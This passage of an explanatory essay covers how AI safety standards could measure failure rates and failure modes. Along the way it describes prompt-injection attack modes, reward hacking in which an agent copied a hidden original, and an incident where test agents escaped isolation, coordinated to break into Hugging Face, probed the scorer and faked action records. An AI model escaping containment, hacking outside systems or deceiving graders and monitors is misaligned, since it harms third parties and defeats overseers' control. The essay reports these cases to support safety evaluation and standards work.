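# The evidence AI safety standards need: how systems fail, how often, and under attack

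## What a safety standard has to know about a system

A safety standard sets out what a product must achieve, or what its maker must do, to keep the risk of harm at a level people accept, and how someone can check the result. Plugs, lifts, pacemakers and airliners all have them. The AI systems that companies now connect to email accounts and file stores mostly have nothing comparable. A good part of the reason is that a standard would depend on facts researchers are still trying to establish: how these systems fail, how often, and whether this changes when someone is trying to make them fail.

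Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". According to a note under the entry, standards should build on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding by referring to them.

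The drafting rules that IEC shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define a requirement as a statement of objectively verifiable criteria that a product must meet to claim conformity with a standard (ISO/IEC, 2021). Requirements use the word "shall". Recommendations use "should", and a manufacturer can ignore them and still conform.

A performance requirement states the result a product must achieve, while a process requirement states the steps its maker must follow. The drafting rules favour performance requirements wherever possible. In their example, a standard for a table should state how stable and strong it must be rather than require four wooden legs, so that the maker is free to find a better design. Standards also usually leave out manufacturing steps and rely on tests of the finished product. Pressure vessels are an exception, and their manufacture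 may need to be inspected, presumably because a bad weld can go unnoticed until it bursts.

AI standards so far are mostly about process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led survey, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an organisational standard whose objectives range from accountability to having enough AI expertise. A company could meet objectives like these without learning how often its software fails, for example by deleting the wrong file.

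Another ISO/IEC drafting rule, which is especially restrictive for AI, allows a requirement into a standard only if someone can verify it. The rule excludes subjective wording such as "sufficiently strong", as well as any figure for reliability or lifetime that no known test can confirm in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace such a test.

This checking is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as the demonstration that an object (a product, a service, an organisation) fulfils stated requirements. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Inspection examines the object and can draw on professional judgement, while an audit gathers information, about a management system for instance, and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. Assessments are also classified by who carries them out. A maker who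 assesses its own product carries out a first-party assessment, and a buyer or user carries out a second-party one. A third party must be independent of the maker and have no interest as a user, so a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control is still first-party. This distinction matters in AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues report, the developer chose and paid the assessor and set the scope in many early audits described as external.

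### Risk, and the three questions it raises

The usual reference for what a safety standard's requirements should be about is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, better known as Guide 51. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context under the current values of their society. Some risk always remains, and the guide even advises drafters to avoid the adjective "safe" and name the objective instead, so that a "safe floor-covering" becomes a slip-resistant one.

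Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. An office agent shows how these fit together. It is an AI system with access to an employee's email and files: it reads messages, sends replies, sorts documents and deletes what the employee tells it to delete. The hazard is its permission to send and delete. Exposure means a task during which that permission is switched on. The hazardous event might be that the agent, told to tidy a folder, deletes the signed contracts in it, and the damage stays small if someone notices and has a backup. (A leaked salary list would be a harm too, though it fits Guide 51's wording only with some stretching.)

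The guide leaves open how the elements combine. The simplest reading is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{event})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the permission is on in half of all tasks, that the agent deletes something unasked in 1 in 1,000 of those tasks, and that the employee recovers the file nine times in ten. Harm then occurs in 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 of tasks, or one in 20,000. This rate doesn't measure severity, since a lost draft and a lost contract each count as one harm.

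To fill in such a line, someone has to know which events count as failures and how often each one happens. The numbers must also stay accurate when a person is trying to change them. Guide 51 partly covers this by requiring drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. But its example users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Somebody who sends the employee an email with hidden instructions for the agent is not a user, and will keep trying wordings until one works. If that raises the middle factor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and the attacker gets the agent to send something, which no backup can undo, the same agent does harm in a quarter of the tasks the attacker reaches.

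### What a mature answer looks like

Some industries can put numbers on these things. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which IEC (2022) explains as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A typical case is the system that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. A hazard and risk analysis comes first, as the ILO Encyclopaedia describes in its account of the draft standard, and from it follows the safety integrity level (SIL) that the protective function must reach. Pepperl+Fuchs, an equipment maker, tabulates the levels for functions that come into play no more than once a year:

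| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Dangerous failures, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

According to HSE, the British safety regulator, functions in more frequent or continuous use get a failure rate per hour instead. A failure of the shut-off valve endangers people only when the pressure rises, so what matters is whether the valve works then. A controller that runs all day can fail dangerously at any hour. Every failure figure therefore has a unit, which depends on how the equipment is used.

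The best-known target comes from civil aviation in the United States, where failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues trace this figure to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so flying test aircraft and counting crashes cannot show that a design meets the target.

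What engineers do have is knowledge of the parts. Schneider Electric, another equipment maker, describes the calculation for the hourly rate. Each component of a safety function has an average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), the designer adds up the values along the chain, and the total must stay under the limit for the level:

$$\text{PFH}_{\text{function}} = \text{PFH}_{\text{sensor}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{logic}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{valve}}$$

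Adding the failure rates works because a simple chain of components fails when any one of them does, and because the rates are tiny. It also requires a trustworthy failure rate for the sensor, which normally comes from records of many near-identical sensors running for years. Whole industries keep such records, and Arnold and Toner (2021) point to the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation incidents as a model for AI in *AI Accidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

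Even in these industries, failure rates are harder to calculate for software. The IEC includes systematic failures, such as those caused by software, under safety integrity alongside random hardware failures. But a programming fault is in the code from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right input arrives, so it has no steady failure rate to look up in a parts catalogue. If a control system does not follow IEC 61508, the standard does not let a plant owner claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years, however well the system seems to have run.

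### Why a general-purpose model is harder

An office agent is a system built around a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, fitted to data, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The rest of the system includes the company's instructions, the tools and permissions, any filters, and the people who approve or reject the agent's actions. These parts affect how the system can fail. The same model in a chat window without tools, for example, cannot delete anything. A failure rate therefore applies to a whole system under stated conditions of use, meaning the mix of users, inputs, tools and permissions it meets in use.

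The designer of a shut-off valve starts from a specification, chooses parts that meet it, and can call any departure from it a fault. Model developers also write specifications, and Ziosi and colleagues describe detailed ones that set out how a model should behave and guide the people who train, evaluate and refine it. But a model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody builds that behaviour part by part from the specification. Testers can compare an answer with the specification, but no specification can list every request an office worker might make. A model also has no components whose failure rates could be added up, so the evidence has to come from testing. Arnold and Toner noted that engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively or analyse them mathematically, but that modern AI has too many possibilities for either. A standard on deleted contracts would be concerned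 with extreme cases, and they wrote that checking a sample of decisions gives no confidence about those, though it may show that a system behaves acceptably on average.

A model can also answer the same request differently each time, because the software usually picks each piece of text at random, according to the model's probabilities. A system asked to tidy a folder might organize the files on one run and delete them on the next. Passing a test item once is therefore weak evidence that the system will pass it again.

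Safety standards also need information about a system's intended use. Guide 51 defines intended use by the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, by generally understood patterns of use. A general-purpose model has few settled patterns of use. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially where capabilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools. They say general-purpose systems strain hazard-analysis methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic machines. They also report that evaluation results can shift with small differences in prompting and implementation. This is a problem for products whose developers periodically replace the model and whose customers rewrite the instructions in between. There is no agreed list of tests to repeat after a model update, whereas a valve maker who changes a seal has a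 fair idea which tests to repeat.

AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. Copies of an agent are cheap to run, so a developer can put one through many thousands of tasks in a simulated office, which no one could do with an aircraft. However, the simulated office may not resemble the real one.

### Where the call for evidence came from

In July 2021, when the available examples were driverless taxis, power-grid software and missile-warning systems, Arnold and Toner found no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test real-world systems for accident risk. They recommended that American policymakers share information about accidents and near misses, fund research on AI safety, invest in standards and testing capacity, and work across borders. For testing, they proposed that Congress fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build a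 national testbed, with standard datasets, code and environments for stress-testing public and private systems.

The list of gaps was still long in February 2026. Ziosi and colleagues went through risk management stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the open problems by kind. They found no scientific consensus on how assessments can stay valid and reproducible as systems grow more capable, or on how well safeguards (measures that prevent a failure or limit its harm) work in operation. Many safeguards are so new that they have no track record. The paper classed the question of how to tie acceptable risk to actual harms as a mismatch between AI practice and established risk management. Incident databases exist, but they are far from providing failure rates like those available for sensors. Many depend on voluntary reports, so they may capture the incidents that drew publicity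 rather than the most frequent or most harmful ones.

### A clause with blanks in it

A standard for the office agent might one day contain a sentence like this, with the unsettled words in italics:

> The agent shall not delete or send anything *without its user's request* more than once in *N* *tasks*, at *a stated confidence*, including *under attack*.

"The agent must not delete or send anything the user didn't ask it to" is a performance requirement. Deletions and sent messages are easy to check because the file store and mail server keep logs, although the standard must still define whether overwriting a document with a blank page counts as deletion. It is harder to determine what the user asked for. "Clean up my inbox" permits some deletions and not others, and two reasonable colleagues could disagree about a newsletter from last week. Without a rule that classifies such cases consistently,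 two laboratories will count different failures in the same log.

A clause in a safety standard has to say what counts as a task, which could be one reply or a day's work. It also has to specify which tasks a test includes and in what proportions, because an agent that fails only when it works with shared folders will look excellent in a test with few of them.

The choice of N depends on how many failures are acceptable and how many tasks can be tested. In a company where 10,000 people each give the agent 20 tasks a day, N = 1,000 would allow 200 unasked deletions or messages a day, and N = 1,000,000 would allow one every five days. Most employers would want an N closer to 1,000,000. But the ISO/IEC rule on verifiability bars a standard from including an N that no test can confirm in a reasonable time. A drafter could choose a small N today, which would make the clause testable but give employers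 little protection.

A confidence level, such as 95 per cent, expresses how far to trust a count from a sample, assuming the sample came from the conditions in which the system will be used. For a new agent, nobody knows those conditions yet.

The rate of failure under attack may be the hardest to state. A rate such as "once in N tasks" describes tasks that arrive in some natural mix, but an attacker sends the worst input they can find and sends it again if it works. The rate is meaningful only if the drafters specify who the attacker is, what access they have and how many attempts they get. Even then, a rate measured against last year's attackers may not hold against someone who has studied the agent's defences.

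## What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system departs from its requirements, described so that someone else would recognise it next time. Two laboratories can count the same failures in the office agent's logs only if they use the same description. A failure is a single event, such as the agent deleting the signed contracts. Its mode might be "deletes a file the user wanted to keep, after classing it as out of date". "Does something wrong" is too broad to help anyone repair a failure, because it covers all of them, and "deletes the Henderson contract" is too narrow, because it will probably never happen again.

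### From fault to harm

In computer engineering, a fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure. Suppose the company's instructions tell the agent to remove out-of-date files but don't explain how to recognise them. That gap is the fault, and it exists before the agent starts work. An employee then asks the agent to tidy a client folder. The agent lists the signed contracts as out of date in its working notes because the folder also contains a draft with a later date. This list is an error, a wrong state inside the system that has not yet affected anything outside it. When the agent deletes the contracts, the error leads to a failure.

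The hazard was the permission to delete, which was present throughout. The incident is the whole episode as the company would report it, even if the employee restored the contracts from a backup five minutes later. Harm follows only if she can't restore them and the company then loses a dispute because it has no signature to show.

Different faults can cause the same failure mode. An email with hidden instructions could also make the agent classify the contracts as out of date, and the deletion log would look the same.

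When a trained model fails, the underlying fault is often the hardest part to find. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap, points out that such systems aren't built from separable modules, which makes the cause of an error difficult to locate, and that short code patches cannot make them error-free. A description of an AI system's failure mode therefore has to start from observable behaviour and include the cause as a hypothesis, with whatever evidence there is for it.

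### A failure needs something to fail

Verification means checking that a product meets its requirements. The check makes sense only if the product could fail, so somebody must first define what would count as failure. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), an online essay by David Manheim, argued that AI developers had skipped this step. A metal rod, by contrast, might be rated for a certain load, over a certain time, in a certain temperature range. A tester can check all of these, and the rod passes or fails for a given application.

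In Manheim's view, nobody had set such a standard for language models by stating what they must do, what they must not do, or where people should not use them. Red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, could check for many known failure modes, but not against a standard set beforehand. He concluded that without one, it was "meaningless" to explore or verify a model's safety.

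In the comments, one reader objected that a rod in a car is just as strong whether or not a standard for it exists. Manheim agreed that some things are safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows about them, but said his complaint was about people's claims. Another reader replied that people can recognise some unsafe behaviour without a standard and can try to provoke it. This reader cited ARC, a group that had red-teamed the model GPT-4, and argued that its failure to make the model do dangerous things was evidence that this is hard.

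The size of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Call a model "easy" if dangerous behaviour is easy to provoke and "hard" if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after a search that finds nothing:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{nothing})}{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{nothing})} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(\text{nothing} \mid \text{easy})}{P(\text{nothing} \mid \text{hard})}$$

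Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team finds the behaviour 80 per cent of the time in an easy model and 10 per cent of the time in a hard one. The chance of finding nothing is then 20 per cent in an easy model and 90 per cent in a hard one. If the model was equally likely to be either, an empty search lowers the chance that it is easy from 50 to about 18 per cent. This calculation doesn't require a standard, but it does require someone to define "dangerous".

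Manheim's narrower restatement allows for this. It holds that nobody can claim a system is safe in some specific way unless someone can say what would make it unsafe in that way. This is hard to dispute, and it is much weaker than the claim that testing without a standard is meaningless. A partial specification, such as a list of forbidden outcomes, is enough to test for those outcomes. Testers can check whether the office agent ever deletes a file without a request even if nobody has agreed on how polite its emails should be, though the result is not evidence about the emails.

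Developers have also written down more since 2023, including the detailed behaviour specifications that Ziosi and colleagues describe. But a company's specification may not match what its customers, or the people who receive the agent's emails, would have required.

### Ways of sorting failures

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the research problems into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in deployment). In the office, a robustness failure might be the agent misreading a folder of oddly named scans. A specification failure, which would fall under alignment in their scheme, happens when the agent pursues a stated target that misses what people meant, for example by deleting the largest files when told to bring a folder under a size limit. Monitoring fails if 300 deletions in a minute set off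 no alarm. A single lost contract could involve all of these failures, so the division is more useful for choosing a repair than for counting events.

Failures also differ in who intends the bad result. In an accident nobody does, in misuse the user does, and in an attack an outsider does, such as the sender of the email with hidden instructions. The consequences can be identical in all three.

Failures also differ in whether the system could have done better. In a capability failure, the system lacks the ability to do the task correctly. For example, an agent can't make out a scanned signature, so it takes a signed contract for a draft. In a propensity failure, the system has the ability but still acts wrongly, as when an agent labels the contract correctly when asked but deletes it anyway to free up space. To measure capability, testers try to get the system's best performance, giving it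 extra time and tools. To measure propensity, they need to see what it usually does under the conditions in which people will use it, though some systems may behave differently when they are under test. A more capable model should have fewer capability failures, but its new abilities may make new propensity failures possible.

Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in agents uses two more divisions. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for instance by giving some users worse service than others. Each failure mode is also either novel, meaning unique to agents, or familiar but more important in agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's red team catalogued failures from its own tests of Microsoft's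 agents, had groups across the company vet them, and then interviewed outside practitioners. The white paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, calls this method a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how a system can fail and what would follow.

The first version was partly a forecast. In June 2026, after twelve months of red teaming deployed agents, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reported that the findings had confirmed some predictions and falsified others, and added seven modes:

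| Added failure mode | What it could look like in an office |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plug-in from a public catalogue carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | An instruction that looks like part of the job redirects the agent to a different goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim |
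| Visual attack | Text too small for a person to read on the screen instructs the agent |
| Session contamination | Material planted early in a long session biases later steps |
| Plug-in protocol abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the instructions of a trusted one |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals which tools it has, or what makes it ask for approval |

Some of these entries describe a method of attack and others describe a result, so one event can fit two entries. For example, tiny text on a screen could redirect the agent's goal. This overlap matters little in a list meant to prompt ideas, and Microsoft presents the taxonomy as a threat-modelling tool rather than a compliance checklist. But a standard that counts failures would need a rule for handling it. The announcement doesn't give the total number of modes or any measure of how consistently different people apply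 them.

A taxonomy from the University of California, Berkeley, does measure consistency. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined 150 records of several language-model agents working together and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the finished task. For example, an agent may repeat steps it has already completed or fail to pass on information that another agent needs. A later version of the paper provides more than 1,600 labelled records.

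The Berkeley-led team reported an agreement between human annotators of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94 of 100 logs and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.44 divided by 0.5, or 0.88. But if the failure is rare and each annotator marks it in only 5 logs, chance agreement rises to 90.5 per cent, because both mostly answer "no", and the same 94 agreements give a kappa of about 0.37. When a failure is rare, annotators can have high raw agreement and still seldom agree on which logs contain it.

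The two lists have little in common, mostly because their makers collected material differently. Microsoft's red team looked for failures an attacker could cause, and the Berkeley-led team looked at ordinary work that went wrong without an attacker, so neither list can replace the other.

### Cases that strain the definition

A standard has to specify whose requirements count and which take priority when they conflict. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email a colleague's medical records to a newspaper, and it does. The clause in the previous section forbids sending anything "without its user's request", so the agent has not violated it. The email is a failure only if the developer, the employer or the law sets a requirement that applies whatever the user asks.

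An agent that refuses a harmless request has failed to do its job, though this usually isn't a safety failure. A test that only checks for forbidden outcomes, such as deleting a contract, can't detect this kind of failure, and an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score. Any such test therefore also needs to measure how much useful work the agent does.

Agents can also get the right result by forbidden means. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the set-up to reach the original and copied it exactly. The automatic grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely later. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. The drafting rules in the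 previous section favour requirements on results, but here the result looked perfect, so only a requirement on the means would have caught the failure. Such requirements are hard to write because, as OpenAI notes, people sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

The definition is hardest to apply when several agents each behave acceptably but the joint result is bad. Suppose one agent archives files nobody has opened for a year, as instructed, and another empties the archive every month to save storage. Signed contracts are deleted, though neither agent broke a rule. The combined system has still failed, but people can recognize the failure only if someone has written a requirement for that system, such as "no signed contract leaves the company's storage". Something similar can happen with a single agent over time. Microsoft's red team got past human approval with chains of steps that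 called for review as a whole, although no single step clearly did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI meant the test environment to be isolated, and it switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Hundreds of agents got out and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

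OpenAI's account and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, contain enough to fill in a failure-mode record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | An agent that cannot complete a task by permitted means goes outside the test environment in search of a passing score |
| Requirement | Use only the stated weakness, with no open internet access and no contact with other agents |
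| Trigger | Tasks with no known solution, and a large budget for working on them |
| Mechanism | Persistent search for other routes, shared through messages between agents, after training that had rewarded similar detours |
| Effect | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories |
| Missing barrier | Containment that held when one shared service failed, a decision to stop the test after early alerts, and the safeguards used in products |

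The evidence for the trigger is fairly strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of time, because agents with larger budgets were also more likely to join the board, and agents have more reason to use their whole budget on a hard task. Removing the impossible tasks or cutting the budgets might fix the problem, but we can't tell from these figures which would help more.

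The message board began as a misuse of an internal service that supplied software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and METR believes the group reached milestones that a lone agent could not have. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

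OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR puts more weight on their search for information about the scorer, the program that would grade them. METR used AI tools to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main aim for around 60 per cent. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the two aims often overlap.

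The agents also didn't need the attack to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They continued because they wrongly assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. If they had submitted the flags, OpenAI's test would have recorded successes.

This was mainly a propensity failure. The instructions ruled out other routes, and METR found agents whose reasoning acknowledged this, such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent declined to take part. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of the test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products, so the propensity depends on the whole system, not just the model. The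 experiments were preliminary, and a ratio doesn't give the actual rate. If the rate started at 50 runs in 100, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in 200.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the attack, to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the mechanism.

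OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events, but its own timeline gives reason to qualify that description. Agents had started leaving each other messages through the same service in May, and OpenAI's later review found that unauthorised probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents METR had documented across the major AI companies.

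The barriers failed in different ways. The product safeguards had been deliberately left out. OpenAI later ran one of them, a second model that reviews risky actions, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That is encouraging but limited, because the reviewer saw the actions only afterwards and the agents, which might well have tried to deceive it, had no chance to react. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases it saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. It also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, though only as small tests. Staff could have intervened but did not do so in time. On June 27 an alert led them to the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Axios'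 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as one of warnings missed or not acted on, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. The company took the service offline, closed the weakness the agents had used and resumed cyber tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had a new way to leave messages, and by the night of July 9 one had found another route to the internet. Someone who recorded the weakness as the failure mode could have marked it as resolved on July 6, but a record of the agents' behaviour would have stayed open because the behaviour continued.

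## How failure modes are found, and how many remain unfound

OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face break-in precisely only after it had happened. Engineers try to describe failures before they happen. They can reason from a system's design, read about accidents to similar systems, or test the system to try to make it fail. These methods add to the list of known failure modes but can't show that the list is complete, so a developer also needs a rough estimate of how many failure modes remain unfound.

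### Reasoning from the design

Analysts using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method behind Microsoft's taxonomy, examine a system part by part. For each part, according to Ziosi and colleagues, they write down how it can fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow, and which controls exist. For example, the office agent's file search can return an old version of a document because its index is out of date, and the agent might then send a customer last year's prices. One control would be to check the document's date before sending.

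Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits machines whose parts fail in known ways. In an AI agent, the most important part is the model, which analysts can't break into smaller parts. Analysts can also miss failures in which every part works as intended, such as the one in the previous section where two agents, each following its instructions, together deleted signed contracts.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could deviate from what its designers intended, rather than for broken parts. The method dates from the 1970s, and the process industries use it widely, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) sets out the steps. A team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes that matter at each node. It then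 combines the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. In a chemical plant, combining "more" with "pressure" identifies the risk that a tank might burst. For the office agent, combining "more" with "files deleted" identifies the risk that it deletes more than the user asked, and "other than" identifies the risk that it deletes the wrong file.

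The guide words only prompt people to think, so the results depend on who takes part. According to the HAZOP–UML paper, results become questionable when the study's boundary is too wide or there are too many or too few guide words. The boundary is hard to set for an office agent, because its emails can trigger other companies' agents.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, where a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the office agent, a loss might be that a signed contract is gone for good, and the hazard that the agent can delete files that have no backup. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and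 what information comes back. The employee instructs the agent, the agent commands the file store, and the IT department can suspend the agent. The third step goes through every command and asks how it could be unsafe:

| How the command is unsafe | Agent deletes files | IT department suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agent keeps a customer's data past the legal deadline for erasing it | Nobody suspends the agent while it empties a shared folder |
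| Given, with a harmful result | Agent deletes the signed contracts | Suspension interrupts a move, and half the files are in neither folder |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Agent deletes the originals before the archive copy is complete | Suspension comes after the agent has overwritten the backups |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | Agent goes on deleting after the folder is under its size limit | IT lifts the suspension before anyone has found the cause |

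In the last step, analysts work out how each entry in the table could come about. For example, originals might be deleted too early because the file store reports "copy accepted" when copying begins and the agent takes this to mean "copy complete". Both programs would be working as designed, so an analysis of one part at a time could easily miss the problem. STPA is good at finding such failures. It also covers the people involved, and half the table is about the IT department.

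Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI research agent that might leak its company's code. The causes Mylius identified included security staff who lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers object, and a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve its work. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and Mylius argued that STPA exposed factors the sketch had left out. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have exposed the same factors.

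Other researchers have applied STPA to different parts of AI work. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted it into a guideline for AI systems and found potential sources of harm in both their development and their operation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with known errors still in it. These hazards are plausible and fairly easy to fix.

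A list of plausible hazards doesn't show how many real failures the method would have caught. The closest Mylius's paper comes to such evidence is a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. Google judged that if it had known at the outset about the defects they found, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the amount of work, but Google made the judgement in hindsight and about conventional software.

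According to Mylius, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks as of 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

### Learning from accidents

An accident report can show that a failure mode exists, which reasoning about a design cannot do. Two public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Ziosi and colleagues recommend both as references for what could go wrong. They note that AI risk standards also suggest using market data, usability studies and expert interviews.

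Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which can distort the data enough to make a rarer failure look more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that office agents delete a wanted file 10,000 times in a year and that one case in 1,000 reaches a database. They also send a salary list to the wrong person 50 times, and two cases in five reach the database because journalists like to cover such leaks. The database then holds 10 deletions and 20 leaks, so leaks look twice as common as deletions even though deletions are 200 times as common. The database can also understate severity, since a company with a serious loss may have legal reasons to keep quiet.

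The databases also lack most of the near misses that Arnold and Toner wanted shared. Near misses should be far more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they would be the better source for a list of failure modes.

A thorough investigation of one event can reveal more than a hundred short database entries. CAST, STPA's companion method for such investigations, uses the same diagram of controllers and commands. Mylius lists studies that applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. But an investigation can start only after something has gone wrong, and a new model may fail in ways no earlier one did.

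### Searching for failures

In exploratory red teaming, a tester picks a goal, such as getting the agent to send a file outside the company, tries something, reads the response and decides what to try next. Every finding comes with a working example, which shows that the failure is possible. The tester will miss whatever they don't think of or can't set up. An afternoon of testing is unlikely to reveal a failure that takes three weeks of ordinary use to develop or that requires hundreds of agents at once, as at Hugging Face.

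Automated auditing uses another model to do this work. The auditing model invents a situation, plays the user and follows up on anything odd in the target model's behaviour. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, expands short "seed" instructions into long conversations and scores them for worrying behaviour. It can run thousands of conversations while a human tester runs a few dozen, but the seeds largely determine what it tests. A newer approach, abstractive red-teaming, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced in March 2026, searches for categories of user queries that reliably produce bad behaviour, and these are closer to failure modes than single bad conversations are.

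### Planting defects to test the search

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the audit may be poor. To tell which, researchers can train a known defect into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They call this an auditing game.

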